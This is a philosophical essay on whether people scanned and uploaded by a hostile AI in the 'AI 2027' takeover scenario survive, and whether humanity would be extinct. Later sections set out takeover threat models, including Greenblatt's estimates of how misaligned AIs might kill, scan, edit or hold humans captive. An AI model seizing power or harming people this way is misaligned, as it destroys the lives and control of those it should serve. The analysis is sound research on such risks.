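For a fairer comparison, PhilPapers looks at similar departments in both years and counts only people who endorsed a single answer. It then calculates a "swing", which for a question with two answers is half the change in one answer's lead over the other. The ten largest swings ranged from 7.5 points down to 3.1, and none concerned teletransporters or personal identity, so the swing on the teletransporter question was at most 3.1 points. Survival led death by 5 points in 2009, and a swing of that size would have put it about a point behind in 2020. Most of the apparent move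 towards death must therefore have come from polling different people and calculating the results differently.

Neither question had one of the ten largest swings among philosophers who answered both surveys, either. Swings are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out. Even so, the profession's views seem to have changed very little over eleven years of further argument.

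### People who work on preserving brains

Biostasis is the preservation of people, usually just after legal death, in the hope that someone will eventually be able to revive them. People who work in the field have more practical reasons than most philosophers to ask whether a scan could save anyone. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. Most were researchers, and many had carried out preservation procedures.

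One question was about whole brain emulation as a way of reviving the respondent. It told people to imagine the best possible emulation, so that doubts about engineering would not affect their answers. They replied as follows:

- 13 (59 per cent) mostly or fully expected it to be revival and to allow continuity of experience
- 3 (14 per cent) leaned towards that view
- 1 (5 per cent) was unsure
- 1 (5 per cent) leaned against it
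- 4 (18 per cent) mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival or allow continuity of experience

Almost three-quarters of the practitioners therefore thought, at least tentatively, that they could survive as an upload, compared with just over a quarter of the philosophers. This is probably partly because people who do not expect a scan to save anyone have less reason to enter the field. They still have some reason, since a preserved brain might one day be repaired instead of scanned, but the practitioners thought emulation was the most likely method to work. On average, they gave it a 62 per cent chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, compared with 53 per cent for rebuilding the body molecule by molecule and 23 per cent for repairing its cells.

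With only 22 respondents, one person changing their answer would move the result by more than 4 percentage points. The answer options also tied revival to continuity of experience, so someone who agreed with Parfit that an upload could be about as good as survival without being the same person had no obvious choice. McKenzie and colleagues mention a 2023 survey of cryonicists that came closer to Parfit's question. About half of its respondents felt that an emulation would be them "in the ways that matter".

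### What neuroscientists and doctors were estimating

Two further surveys produced figures that are easy to mistake for estimates of the chance of survival. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories. Their median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that a brain successfully preserved with chemicals and cold would hold enough information, in theory, for someone to decode "at least some" long-term memories. That is a much weaker condition than keeping all, or even most, of a person's memories.

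The neuroscientists also answered a more demanding question about emulation. Their median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory use a preserved brain to build an emulation that accurately reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. This rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the activity of that brain's cells before preserving it. The lower estimate would usually apply to the victims in *AI 2027*, because the robots reach them after they die.

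Respondents disagreed more sharply than these medians suggest. On the question about decoding memories, their estimates clustered around 10 per cent and around 75 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the neuroscientists contacted replied, and those who find the subject absurd may have been the least likely to do so.

Doctors were more sceptical. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians. They read about a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose brain was intact down to its synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, "such that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". When asked about preservation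 more generally, 27.9 per cent found future revival plausible and 47.0 per cent found it implausible.

Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and he and McKenzie also co-wrote the practitioner study, so people with a stake in the field ran all three surveys. That is a reason to read the wording closely, though the results are not especially favorable to biostasis.

Neither group was estimating whether Ana would survive. An animalist could be certain both that her file was perfect and that she was dead. A psychological theorist who believed that a perfect scan would save her could still give her little chance, because so much information might be missing. Multiplying the neuroscientists' 40 per cent by the philosophers' 27.5 per cent would not give the probability that someone survives preservation and emulation, because the 27.5 per cent is the share of philosophers who hold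 a view, not the probability that the view is true.

### What the public makes of uploading

In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), 128 members of the public spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads. One was Simon, from the video game *Soma*. His brain is scanned in 2015, and he wakes as an upload in 2104. His situation is much like Ana's, except that he had been in a car crash and nobody had seized power.

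Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said they would upload if their bodies were dying. Most wanted to remain an original, but 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. Only a minority thought life as an upload would directly continue their previous self, and the most common description was a new chapter in their life. Most were troubled by the thought of no longer being strictly human.

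Thornton and colleagues conclude that participants were closest to branching identity, the view that the original and the upload continue the earlier person equally. The answers do not seem to support such a definite conclusion. People who call marriage or emigration a new chapter do not mean that somebody else will live it, and they could call uploading a new chapter in the same sense. Participants could also be willing to upload without expecting to survive. The benefit they valued most was being there for loved ones after death, and someone might want her family to have the company of a copy even if she did not expect to be there herself.

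The website may also have influenced the answers. Its clips follow Simon from before the scan until after he wakes, which encourages viewers to see one man throughout. No control group answered without watching them. Williams's two descriptions of the same procedure suggest how much such framing could matter. As in Strohminger and Nichols's experiments, the answers may also have little to do with numerical identity.

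### What agreement would prove

Surveys can show how common a view is and, if repeated, whether it lasts. Anyone who says that people obviously survive uploading, or obviously don't, has to explain why so many informed people disagree. It is much less clear that a view's popularity is evidence that it is true. Doctors who agree about a drug have usually seen what happened to patients who took it, whereas philosophers who agree about uploading have all considered the same few imaginary cases, and no result could show that most of them were wrong.

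Opinion could also change without anyone learning more about identity. Chalmers predicts that if gradual uploading became common, most people would come to regard it as survival, because their uploaded friends and relatives would say they were still there. But the uploads would say so whether or not it was true. One of McKenzie's respondents pointed out that a faithful emulation would keep the original's opinions about emulation. The upload of a philosopher who answered "death" in 2020 would remember that answer and might conclude that it was a new person, while the upload of a colleague who answered "survival" could conclude from the same evidence that the procedure had worked.

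## Consent and the kind of life the simulation leads

To estimate how many people an AI takeover would kill, Greenblatt has to decide which uploads count as deaths. In Redwood Research's notes, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive. He counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it on reflection, even if only because of how they were treated afterwards. He also counts any change made without informed consent that the person would consider as bad as death, or that gives them wildly different preferences. He does not count uploads that people agree to or would accept on reflection. In the comments under the Redwood Research post, he adds that an upload the AI pauses and never restarts is also a death.

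### Patients revived against their will

One objection is that consent affects whether an act is wrong, not who exists afterwards. The Ohio Supreme Court's *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hosp., Inc* (1996) concerns Edward Winter, who was hospitalised with chest pains in May 1988. He did not want to be resuscitated, because his wife had deteriorated badly after a resuscitation, and his doctor noted this on his chart. Three days later his heart went into a dangerous rhythm, and a nurse revived him with an electric shock. Winter thanked her for saving his life. Two days after that, a stroke paralysed his right side, and he later sued the hospital. The court described the loss at issue as "neither death nor life, but the prolongation of life".

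A Montana hospital resuscitated Rodney Knoepfle on two consecutive days in March 2016, although he wore a wristband refusing resuscitation. According to a trial brief in *O'Donnell v. Harrison* (2019), he was "very, very upset" and said he would have been in a better place if the staff had left him alone. He lived until March 2018, and the Flathead Beacon reported that a jury awarded his estate more than $400,000.

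Knoepfle survived his resuscitation in 2016, and his complaint was that he had. If Greenblatt's test applied to resuscitation, he would have died, since he had not consented and was not fine with the result. These cases show that a lack of consent cannot by itself turn survival into death, though they do not show that anyone survives uploading, because both men kept their brains. Consent cannot keep anyone alive either. If Olson is right that we are organisms, a volunteer for destructive scanning dies in the scanner.

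Greenblatt's test also has the strange implication that whether someone survived a scan can depend on what happens long afterward. Suppose Ana's upload lives happily for a century and the AI then begins to torture it. If Ana would have objected to the torture, the scan a century earlier apparently killed her.

Greenblatt's definition works better as a way of counting losses. Suppose an AI moved everyone into computers with their agreement and gave them lives they loved. A count of dead bodies would be the same as for a massacre. If the AI left every body alive but rewired every brain to adore it, the count would be zero. Greenblatt's definition gives a more sensible answer in both cases, and he doesn't have to choose between Parfit and Olson to apply it. Its main weakness is that it counts someone whose file the AI deleted the same as someone the AI torments for a thousand years. A forecaster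 could avoid this by reporting separately how many bodies died, how many people had uploads running, and how many of those people would have accepted their situation.

Greenblatt calls it "a mess" to classify uploads that people come to accept, but he doubts that the classification much affects his numbers. Whether the AI keeps people as uploads or physically alive, the main drawback for it is the delay while it rounds them up, so an AI willing to scan them could keep them physically alive with little extra effort. A commenter replies that the AI might still prefer uploads, because it could trade them to a wider range of buyers.

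### Whose reflection counts

Greenblatt does not say when the reflection takes place. Ana could reflect before the scan, or the upload could reflect after some months of its new life. Such verdicts can change greatly over time. Winter refused resuscitation beforehand, thanked the nurse when he woke, and sued after the stroke.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why later gladness can be a poor guide to an earlier choice, and this applies to the upload even though it knows what its life is like. Parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby can predict that they will love the person he becomes and be glad they chose as they did. Their gladness would be reasonable and involve no mistake. But they would also have been glad if they had chosen the implant, so they cannot use the prediction to decide. Ana's upload may likewise be glad of the scan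 that led to its life, but if the robots had passed her house by, the living Ana would have been glad of that. Harman also imagines a drug that harms people while making them happy that they took it. An upload that the AI has edited to approve of the scan is in much the same position, and its approval should count for nothing.

Relying on what Ana would have agreed to beforehand raises a different problem. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient because the patient would agree if she were awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers two objections to this reasoning. The first is that consent nobody gave is not even a weak kind of consent, just as water that might have been there can't relieve thirst. The second is that whatever would have led the patient to agree, such as her wish to go on living, may justify the transfusion by itself.

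Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter, but only for one of the two things people want from autonomy. It can help show that what happens to someone fits her deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, but it cannot give her sovereignty, which is having the decision be hers. So even if Ana would have come to accept the idea, the AI took the decision away from her. It could have asked her, because she was awake, unlike the unconscious patient.

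One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that claims to know better than people do what they would want after a month's thought. The AI might be right, but it might have to emulate Ana for a month to find out what she would conclude. It would then have emulated her before learning whether she wanted to be emulated.

The two kinds of reflection seem best suited to different questions. Ana's own view should decide whether the AI wronged her, because the machine scanned her brain. Once an upload exists, its own wishes should count for more in deciding what happens next. If it wants to go on living, Ana's earlier refusal is a poor reason to delete it.

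### What the upload says about itself

Neither Ana's approval nor the upload's establishes whether the upload is Ana. If we ask the upload, a faithful emulation will give whatever opinion of uploading Ana had. Its answer is evidence that it is Ana only if that answer is more likely if it is Ana than if it is not. But the emulation computes its answer from what was in Ana's brain, which was the same whether the animalists or the psychological theorists are right. If we thought there was an even chance that the upload was Ana before hearing its answer, we should still think so afterward.

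The upload does not seem to have any evidence that others in the dispute lack. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines that someone duplicates a man called Al, along with his surroundings, while he sleeps. Al and the duplicate wake up with experiences that neither can tell apart. Elga argues that Al should then think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* replies that this assumption is reasonable but not required. Either way, Al cannot find out which he is by examining his own experience. Ana's upload may know that it is running on a computer, but everyone else in the dispute knows that too.

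Over the years, the upload might think of a new argument that it is Ana. We should take the argument seriously, but it would be just as good if someone else had thought of it.

The upload's statements can still be evidence about other things. If it describes a family joke that a surviving relative can confirm, the scan probably preserved that memory. If we have separate reasons to think it is conscious, its complaints are evidence that it is suffering. But if the AI has edited the upload, its statements are no longer reliable evidence even for these things, because they may reflect only the answers the AI wanted. One reader of Redwood Research's notes expects that an AI with a distorted trace of concern for humans would usually run crude simulated people who praise its work around the clock.

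### When survival is worse than death

If the upload is Ana, whatever the AI does to the upload happens to her. As Gustafsson notes, following Parfit, the relation that matters in survival can hold even if the future person will be miserable. A human captive eventually dies, but an upload can last as long as someone maintains the computer, and the AI can restore the upload from the file if it breaks down. A commenter on the Redwood Research post suspects that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo, and people who aren't religious could feel the same.

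If the upload is not Ana, nothing that happens to it can hurt her. But a new person wakes up in the same conditions, grieving for a family that was never its own. It may seem unclear whether the AI has harmed this person, who would not otherwise exist. American courts have faced a similar question in "wrongful life" cases, in which a disabled child sues over the negligence that led to the child's birth. *The Legal Past, Present and Future of Prenatal Genetic Testing* reports that courts have overwhelmingly rejected these claims. In *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978), the court said that the law is not equipped to compare an impaired life with non-existence.

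This reluctance is reasonable for disabled people, whose lives are usually well worth living. It is much less reasonable for an upload whose life contains nothing but pain. Even if we don't know how to compare such a life with never existing, we can say that it is terrible for whoever lives it. The AI could also stop the pain at any time. So if the upload is conscious, there is a victim, whether or not that victim is the person who was scanned.

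### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager about belief in God. Someone who refuses goes on living, with whatever improvements a biological brain can accept. Uploading gives her a longer life and far greater intelligence if Kurzweil is right that computers can think, but it kills her if Searle is right that they cannot. Agar thinks a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right, or even a smaller one, is enough to make uploading irrational.

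The candidate could not easily reduce this risk by testing the technology first. Surgeons might replace the part of her brain that does arithmetic and ask whether she is still conscious of multiplying 5 by 5. Agar doubts that she would notice any difference, because she would be aware of the answer in either case.

Neil Levy's reply, *Searle's Wager*, criticizes an earlier version of Agar's argument, in which any chance of death above zero was enough to rule out uploading. That rule is unusable because too many ordinary actions carry such a chance. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) reports that Agar conceded this point but argued that the risk is still too high. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers people a bet on their philosophical beliefs, in which they win a small sum of money if they are right and die if they are wrong. Agar is fairly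 sure that physicalism is true but would not bet his life on it.

This example depends largely on the prize being small. If refusing is worth 100 to someone and death is worth 0, an 80 per cent chance of success makes uploading the better bet whenever success is worth more than 125. Agar therefore needs to show that success would not be worth that much. He points out that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million satisfies most of their desires. He thinks people who already had long and healthy lives would likewise gain little that they wanted from a vastly greater intellect. He expects medicine to provide such lives before uploading becomes possible, but accepts that if it does not, uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness, who has little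 to lose.

Nobody offers Ana the wager, so she cannot use it to decide what to do, but it helps explain what the AI took from her. The AI exchanged her life for a chance of another one, a trade she might reasonably have refused even if she thought the chance was high.

The victims in *AI 2027* are closer to Agar's terminal patient. The weapons kill most of them before the robots arrive, so the scan doesn't shorten their lives and may give them some chance of returning. But it could still leave them worse off if the life they return to is not worth living. Agar compares death with an upload's longer, healthier and more intelligent life, and leaves out the possibility of surviving in misery. A LessWrong discussion of his paper, also called *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, mentions the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy someone's upload millions of times and torture it for what would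 feel like aeons.

Someone who feared this could leave an instruction never to run her file, much like the one Winter had his doctor write on his chart. The AI would be as free to ignore her instruction as the nurse was to ignore his, but its motive would be much less likely to be kindness.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone runs Ana's file, but we no longer assume that the scan was complete. To use invented numbers, say there is a 0.8 chance that the upload is conscious. If it is, there is a 0.6 chance that it is faithful enough to be a candidate for being Ana, and if it is both, there is a 0.5 chance that it is the same person. The chance that Ana survives is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24.

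There is a further 0.24 chance that the upload is conscious and faithful but is somebody else, a 0.32 chance that it is conscious but too inaccurate to be Ana, and a 0.2 chance that it is not conscious. So the upload is probably conscious, but it is more likely to be a new person than Ana.

The 0.5 is the hardest figure to interpret. It represents doubt about philosophical theories, and if Parfit is right that the question may have no answer, it may not be the probability of any fact. Someone sure that Ana's relation to any faithful, conscious upload contains what matters could leave the 0.5 out of the calculation. The result, 0.48, would be the chance that Ana has self-interested reason to care about the upload, not the chance that she survives.

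Whether the prospect is good or bad for Ana also depends on what sort of life the upload would have. We assign a good life a value of 50, a miserable one −200, and no experience at all 0. In the table, the value for Ana is the average value of the upload's life multiplied by 0.24, and the value for whoever wakes up, whether or not that is Ana, is the same average multiplied by 0.8.

| Chance that the life is good | Average value of the life | Value for Ana | Value for whoever wakes up |
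|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 12 | 40 |
| 90% | 25 | 6 | 20 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −75 | −18 | −60 |
| 0% | −200 | −48 | −160 |

With these values, the prospect changes from good to bad when the chance of a good life falls below 80 per cent. The chance that the upload is Ana does not affect this threshold. A higher chance only makes a good prospect better for her and a bad one worse. Becoming convinced that uploads are the people scanned would therefore be welcome news for Ana if she trusted the AI and terrible news if she did not.

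Even the top row does not excuse the AI for killing Ana. If she would otherwise have had a life worth 50, the scan replaced it with a prospect worth 12. For someone who was about to die anyway, the same prospect would be a gain of 12.

The table also assumes that the quality of the life is unrelated to the accuracy of the upload. But an AI that was careless about accuracy might also be careless about treating the upload well. The new people would then tend to have worse lives than Ana would, and the last column would be too optimistic.

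## Whether humanity is extinct if only scans or simulations remain

Humanity can survive even though no individual does. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, but their descendants are alive today. The opposite also seems possible. Suppose everybody on Earth volunteers for uploading, the uploads are conscious, and the psychological view of identity is right. Then nobody has died, but no human organisms are left, so the species *Homo sapiens* is extinct.

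Even if we knew whether Ana survived, we would not know whether humanity did. She might survive but be the only person the AI ever runs, or the uploads might all be new people who nevertheless carry on human life, as children do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if emulations of people kept working after the last biological human was gone, and leaves the question open. It suggests that people may find it easier to agree on what counts as extinction than on what would benefit humanity. That is probably true of most disasters, but not of one that leaves only emulations.

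### What "humanity" could mean

Humanity might be a lineage. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is one particular thing extended through time, like a family, rather than a kind of thing, like gold. An organism belongs to a species because of its ancestry, regardless of its traits. Hull concluded that if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again, they would be a new species. On this view, uploads could not keep humanity going, because a program is not an organism and has no biological parents.

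The lineage view has an odd consequence for the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AI engineers human-like creatures that are to us "what corgis are to wolves". If the AI bred them from living human cells, our lineage might continue in them, even though they only sit in offices and approve of things, but if it built their DNA from stored sequences, the line would be broken. Few people who hope that humanity will survive would care which method it used.

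Humanity might instead be a kind, so that anything with the right traits belongs to it. Uploads could belong if the traits are mental ones, such as language and moral reasoning, but not if they include having a human body. Ancestry would be irrelevant, so if people just like us had evolved on a distant planet, they would be part of humanity too. Humanity would then survive even if everyone on Earth died, though that would give people on Earth little comfort.

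"Humanity" might also mean a community, with a culture that people hand down and some control over how they live. Johann Frick imagines separate generations of humans, each starting from scratch and knowing nothing of the one before. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. A society of uploads that remembered our history and governed itself might have a better claim to continue this community than Frick's humans would.

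The simplest definition of humanity, from the Cambridge English Dictionary, is all living human beings. Theories of personal identity matter most under this definition. If the upload is Ana, and Ana was a human being, humanity seems to have at least one member left, though an opponent could answer that she is no longer human or no longer alive.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that the dictionary definition is too simple. She thinks humanity would be over if a disaster left one man and one woman who could feed themselves but not rebuild the population, if a virus took away everybody's ability to reason, or if everyone alive were wretched. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would also be over if uploads replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

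Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why bodies matter. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she answers that we care whether our own kind writes the music and does the science because we feel kinship with them, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the universe. This seems a better reason to exclude AI systems from humanity than to exclude uploads. Ana's sister might feel nothing for the AI that killed her family and still feel kinship with something that remembers sharing a bedroom with her. Finneron-Burns treats both uploads and intelligent machines as replacements for us, but someone who holds a psychological theory of identity would say that uploads are the same people who were scanned.

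Including flourishing in the definition also gives strange results. If a tyrant made everyone miserable and rescuers arrived a century later, it would be more natural to say that humanity had survived in a terrible condition than that the rescuers had brought it back from extinction.

### How the usual definitions treat an archive

In its glossary, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, counts a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same standard to *Homo sapiens*. It distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which people might survive, and from the loss of the ability to reproduce, after which the last generation could still live for decades. By this standard, humanity is extinct in the race ending, even if the scans are stored or run.

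Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, mentions at least six types of human extinction and defines three. Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears forever. Final extinction happens if it disappears forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres applies these definitions to an AI that kills everyone in order to make paperclips. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, since the AI would be our successor. It would also be normative extinction if the AI lacked whatever makes a successor worth having. The same is true of the "race" ending, and the archive of scans doesn't change this while it is unused. If someone ran the scans, the uploads would also be successors, unless psychological theorists are right that they would be the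 scanned people themselves.

The word "forever" matters too, because the AI's memory bank also holds human genomes. If the AI used them to grow new people, and those people belonged to our species, the extinction would not have been terminal. Hull would presumably deny that they belonged to our species, as he did for the pterodactyls.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of such life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An AI that takes over the world is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on Bostrom's definition humanity would not be extinct even if every human had died and nobody had been scanned. The takeover could still be an existential catastrophe, depending on what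 the AI did next. On this view, stored scans would matter only if they improved the prospects for a good future.

Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. EA Forum's *Human extinction* notes that extinction is one of three main types in his scheme. The other two are an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an irreversible dystopia. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent we create, so a free society of uploads would count as humanity. If the AI held the uploads captive permanently, that would be a dystopia, not an extinction. Ord would call both outcomes existential catastrophes, so deciding exactly when humanity ends is less urgent for him than for a biologist.

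People who use these definitions can appear to agree when they do not. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people may both oppose "human extinction" although one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would happily see a better species replace it. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for deliberately replacing ourselves with artificial creatures that would have better lives. If someone says an archive would prevent extinction, we need to know which of these they want to preserve.

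### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt counts an AI takeover as causing extinction if it causes every human in the universe to be dead within 300 years. Under his definition of death, people who live on as uploads and accept this on reflection are not dead. He excludes cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very inhuman, and he ignores any humans the AI later creates who do not derive from people now living.

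By this definition, the race ending is an extinction if nobody ever runs the scans. But since extinction requires every human to be dead, a single contented upload would prevent it, while eight billion uploads who hated what the AI had done to them would not. The definition also leaves unclear whether a person who exists only as a stored scan is dead. If that depends on whether anyone ever runs the scan, an observer who found only unrun scans 250 years after the takeover could not tell whether humanity was extinct, because the observer could not know whether the AI would run them later.

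Greenblatt guesses that extinction is about 25 per cent likely if misaligned AIs take over. Most of this, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion, in which the AIs build so much that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Another 4 points come from AIs that want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. About 5 more points come from the takeover itself, since killing everyone might help it succeed.

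Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion starts from a guess that there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motivation would not be enough, for example because several AIs were racing one another. That leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that AIs have the motivation and that it is enough. After allowing for AIs that care much more than slightly and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

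A commenter objects that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will just buy peaches, not fill 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. Preserving the Earth might require an AI to give up only a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, but that could be a whole galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that much. He adds that humans have this sort of motivation, since even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter can still doubt that an AI would be motivated in this way, and if it would not, the 15 per cent is much too low.

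The 25 per cent also differs from the chance that *Homo sapiens* dies out. If an AI scanned everyone, destroyed their bodies and gave them lives they accepted, the species would have ended, but Greenblatt would count this among the other 75 per cent. Ord's often-quoted estimate is a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Unlike the 25 per cent, it does not assume that a takeover has happened, and it includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost their potential.

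### Four things an AI might do with the archive

The AI might never run the scans, or it might occasionally run one to study it. It might run many as a captive population that it has edited to suit itself. Or the uploads might govern themselves, perhaps because the AI left them alone with their own computer.

The table assumes that the scans are complete, the uploads are conscious, and nobody runs the same scan twice. Each cell gives the fate of the people scanned, then the fate of humanity.

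| View | Never run | Run occasionally for study | Edited and captive | Self-governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalist | All died; extinct | All died; extinct | All died; new people may continue humanity in captivity | All died; new people may continue humanity |
| Psychological | All died; extinct | A few come back for a while; disputed | Depends on the edits; may survive in captivity | Those the AI runs survive; humanity survives unless it is a species |
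| Pattern | All died, or all exist but none are alive; extinct | A few live again for a while; disputed | Depends on the edits; may survive in captivity | Those the AI runs survive; humanity survives unless it is a species |
| Further-fact | Unknown; extinct on Earth | Unknown; disputed | Unknown; may survive in captivity | Unknown; the same people or new ones may continue humanity |
| Parfitian | Nobody has what matters; extinct | A few have it for a while; disputed | The more editing, the less of it they have; may survive in captivity | Those the AI runs have it; "extinct" may be a choice of words |

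If the scans are never run, someone who thinks people are types can say that everyone in the archive still exists. Wiley and Koene allow for a similar verdict on destructive uploading, that it preserves someone's identity although the person dies. But it would be hard to conclude that humanity still exists in any sense that matters. Linguists call Sumerian an extinct language because nobody speaks it, even though it survives on thousands of clay tablets.

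The further-fact view leaves open what happened to the victims, since their souls may have gone elsewhere. But people who believe in an afterlife do not usually think it prevents a population from dying out. If they are right, everyone may have survived even though humanity on Earth is extinct.

**Run occasionally for study.** Suppose the AI wakes Ana for an afternoon, asks her some questions and switches her off. On the psychological view, she is back for the afternoon. She is also back on the pattern view if running the file restores her. Someone who defines humanity as all living people, and counts uploads among them, would have to say that humanity existed that afternoon and then became extinct again. That seems absurd, and it suggests that humanity needs more than one person at a time. Ana would have nobody to talk to, nothing to pass on and no say in what happened to her, whereas the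 people in Frick's isolated generations at least have each other.

An animalist has less to dispute, because on that view the AI has woken a new person who was never an organism. A series of such people, each alone in a laboratory, would not make a community either. For a Parfitian, Ana's relation to the upload contains what matters in survival, but she gets only one afternoon of questioning.

If an AI holds the scanned people captive and edits them, then on the psychological view their survival depends on how much it changes them and how quickly. A pattern theorist has to decide how much of a pattern can change before it becomes a different one. A Parfitian can say that what matters in survival is preserved to a lesser degree. Those who believe survival depends on a further fact, such as a soul, cannot tell from the files whether anyone has survived, since a soul might remain through any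 amount of editing or might never have transferred to the scan.

Captivity alone does not seem to end humanity. Enslaved and conquered peoples were still peoples, and often kept their languages and religions even when they suffered greatly for it. Finneron-Burns would probably disagree if the captives were wretched, because she counts flourishing as part of what humanity is. Editing is a more serious threat. If the AI replaced the captives' history with one it had written, and removed their ability to object to anything, they would have neither our culture nor the means to start a new one. This case fits Torres's category of normative extinction well, because humanity would have successors who lacked something they ought to have.

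An animalist thinks that everyone the AI scanned is dead, even if the uploads have built a flourishing, self-governing society. But humanity may not be extinct, because the uploads would be new people who had inherited our languages, our laws and their predecessors' memories, and humanity has always continued through new people. An animalist who defines humanity as a community can therefore say that everyone died but humanity survived. A psychological theorist who defines it as a species can hold the reverse, that nobody in the society died but humanity is extinct. These two philosophers agree about all the physical facts but disagree about whether anyone survived and whether humanity did.

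People who think personal identity depends on a further fact, such as having the same soul, can also accept that humanity survived without knowing whether the uploads are the original people. If the uploads are conscious, they can carry on a culture whether they have the old souls or new ones.

Parfit's example of the club that starts meeting again applies more easily to humanity than to a person. Many people refuse to believe that the question of whether they had survived might have no answer, but few would think that humanity has a soul or some other hidden essence. Once we know who governs the uploads, and that they have our memories and culture but no bodies, there may be nothing further to discover about whether they are "humanity", though we would still have to decide whether to be glad that they existed.

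### Does an archive mean that humanity escaped extinction?

The footnote in *AI 2027* suggests only that few people died. A reader might go further and argue that humanity was never extinct:

1. The AI has stored accurate scans of enough people.
2. If someone ran the scans, the uploads would be conscious.
3. The uploads would be the people the AI scanned.
4. If someone could bring a person back, that person still exists.
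5. Humanity is not extinct as long as enough people still exist.
6. Therefore, humanity is not extinct.

Premise 1 is an assumption of the story, though scanning people hours after a biological attack might lose a lot of information. Seth and supporters of integrated information theory would reject premise 2, at least for ordinary computers. Animalists would reject premise 3, but the argument may not need it, because someone who thinks of humanity as a community could say that the uploads would be new people who continued that community.

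The argument fails at premise 4. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes a "von Neumann's Ark", an AI that would wait out a catastrophe in a bunker or a satellite and keep intelligence going after us. According to the paper, plenty of human DNA would be left on the planet, and AI scientists could use it to bring people back. If the possibility of revival were enough to prevent extinction, that DNA would already prevent ours, and nobody would need to build the ark. But the paper describes the ark as a plan for what happens "if we go extinct".

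Conservationists do not treat stored material as survival either. The last Pyrenean ibex died in 2000. Scientists had frozen some of her cells, and in 2003 they used them to produce a clone, which died within minutes of birth. Conservationists still date the ibex's extinction to 2000.

A defender of the archive could reply that a brain scan contains far more of a person than her DNA does. Ana's scan includes her memories and plans, whereas her DNA could give us only something like a twin. Running the scan would therefore restore much more, which makes the archive more valuable, but it does not turn a possible person into an actual one. The patient on the operating table at 18°C is a better comparison for the defender, since nobody thinks she ceased to exist when her brain activity stopped. But her brain is still there, and surgeons are ready to warm it, whereas all that remains of Ana is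 a file that only the being that killed her can run.

A type theorist can still accept premise 4, or at least its conclusion, because on that view people exist whether or not anyone could run them. But if Moravec's suggestion about mathematical existence is right, Ana would exist even if the AI had never scanned her, and so would the rest of us. Humanity could not go extinct in that case, so the argument doesn't show that the scans saved it.

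A weaker but better argument is that an archive could stop the loss from being permanent. This matters for terminal extinction, which lasts forever, and for Bostrom and Ord, who are concerned with lasting damage to humanity's potential. But the mere possibility of revival is not enough here either. The argument depends on how likely someone is to run the scans, and under what conditions. If the AI would never release the people in the archive, the archive adds to the AI's options without adding to humanity's. That would change if the computer were certain to start running the scans by itself in a thousand years, on a planet that the AI had promised to leave alone and would in fact leave alone.

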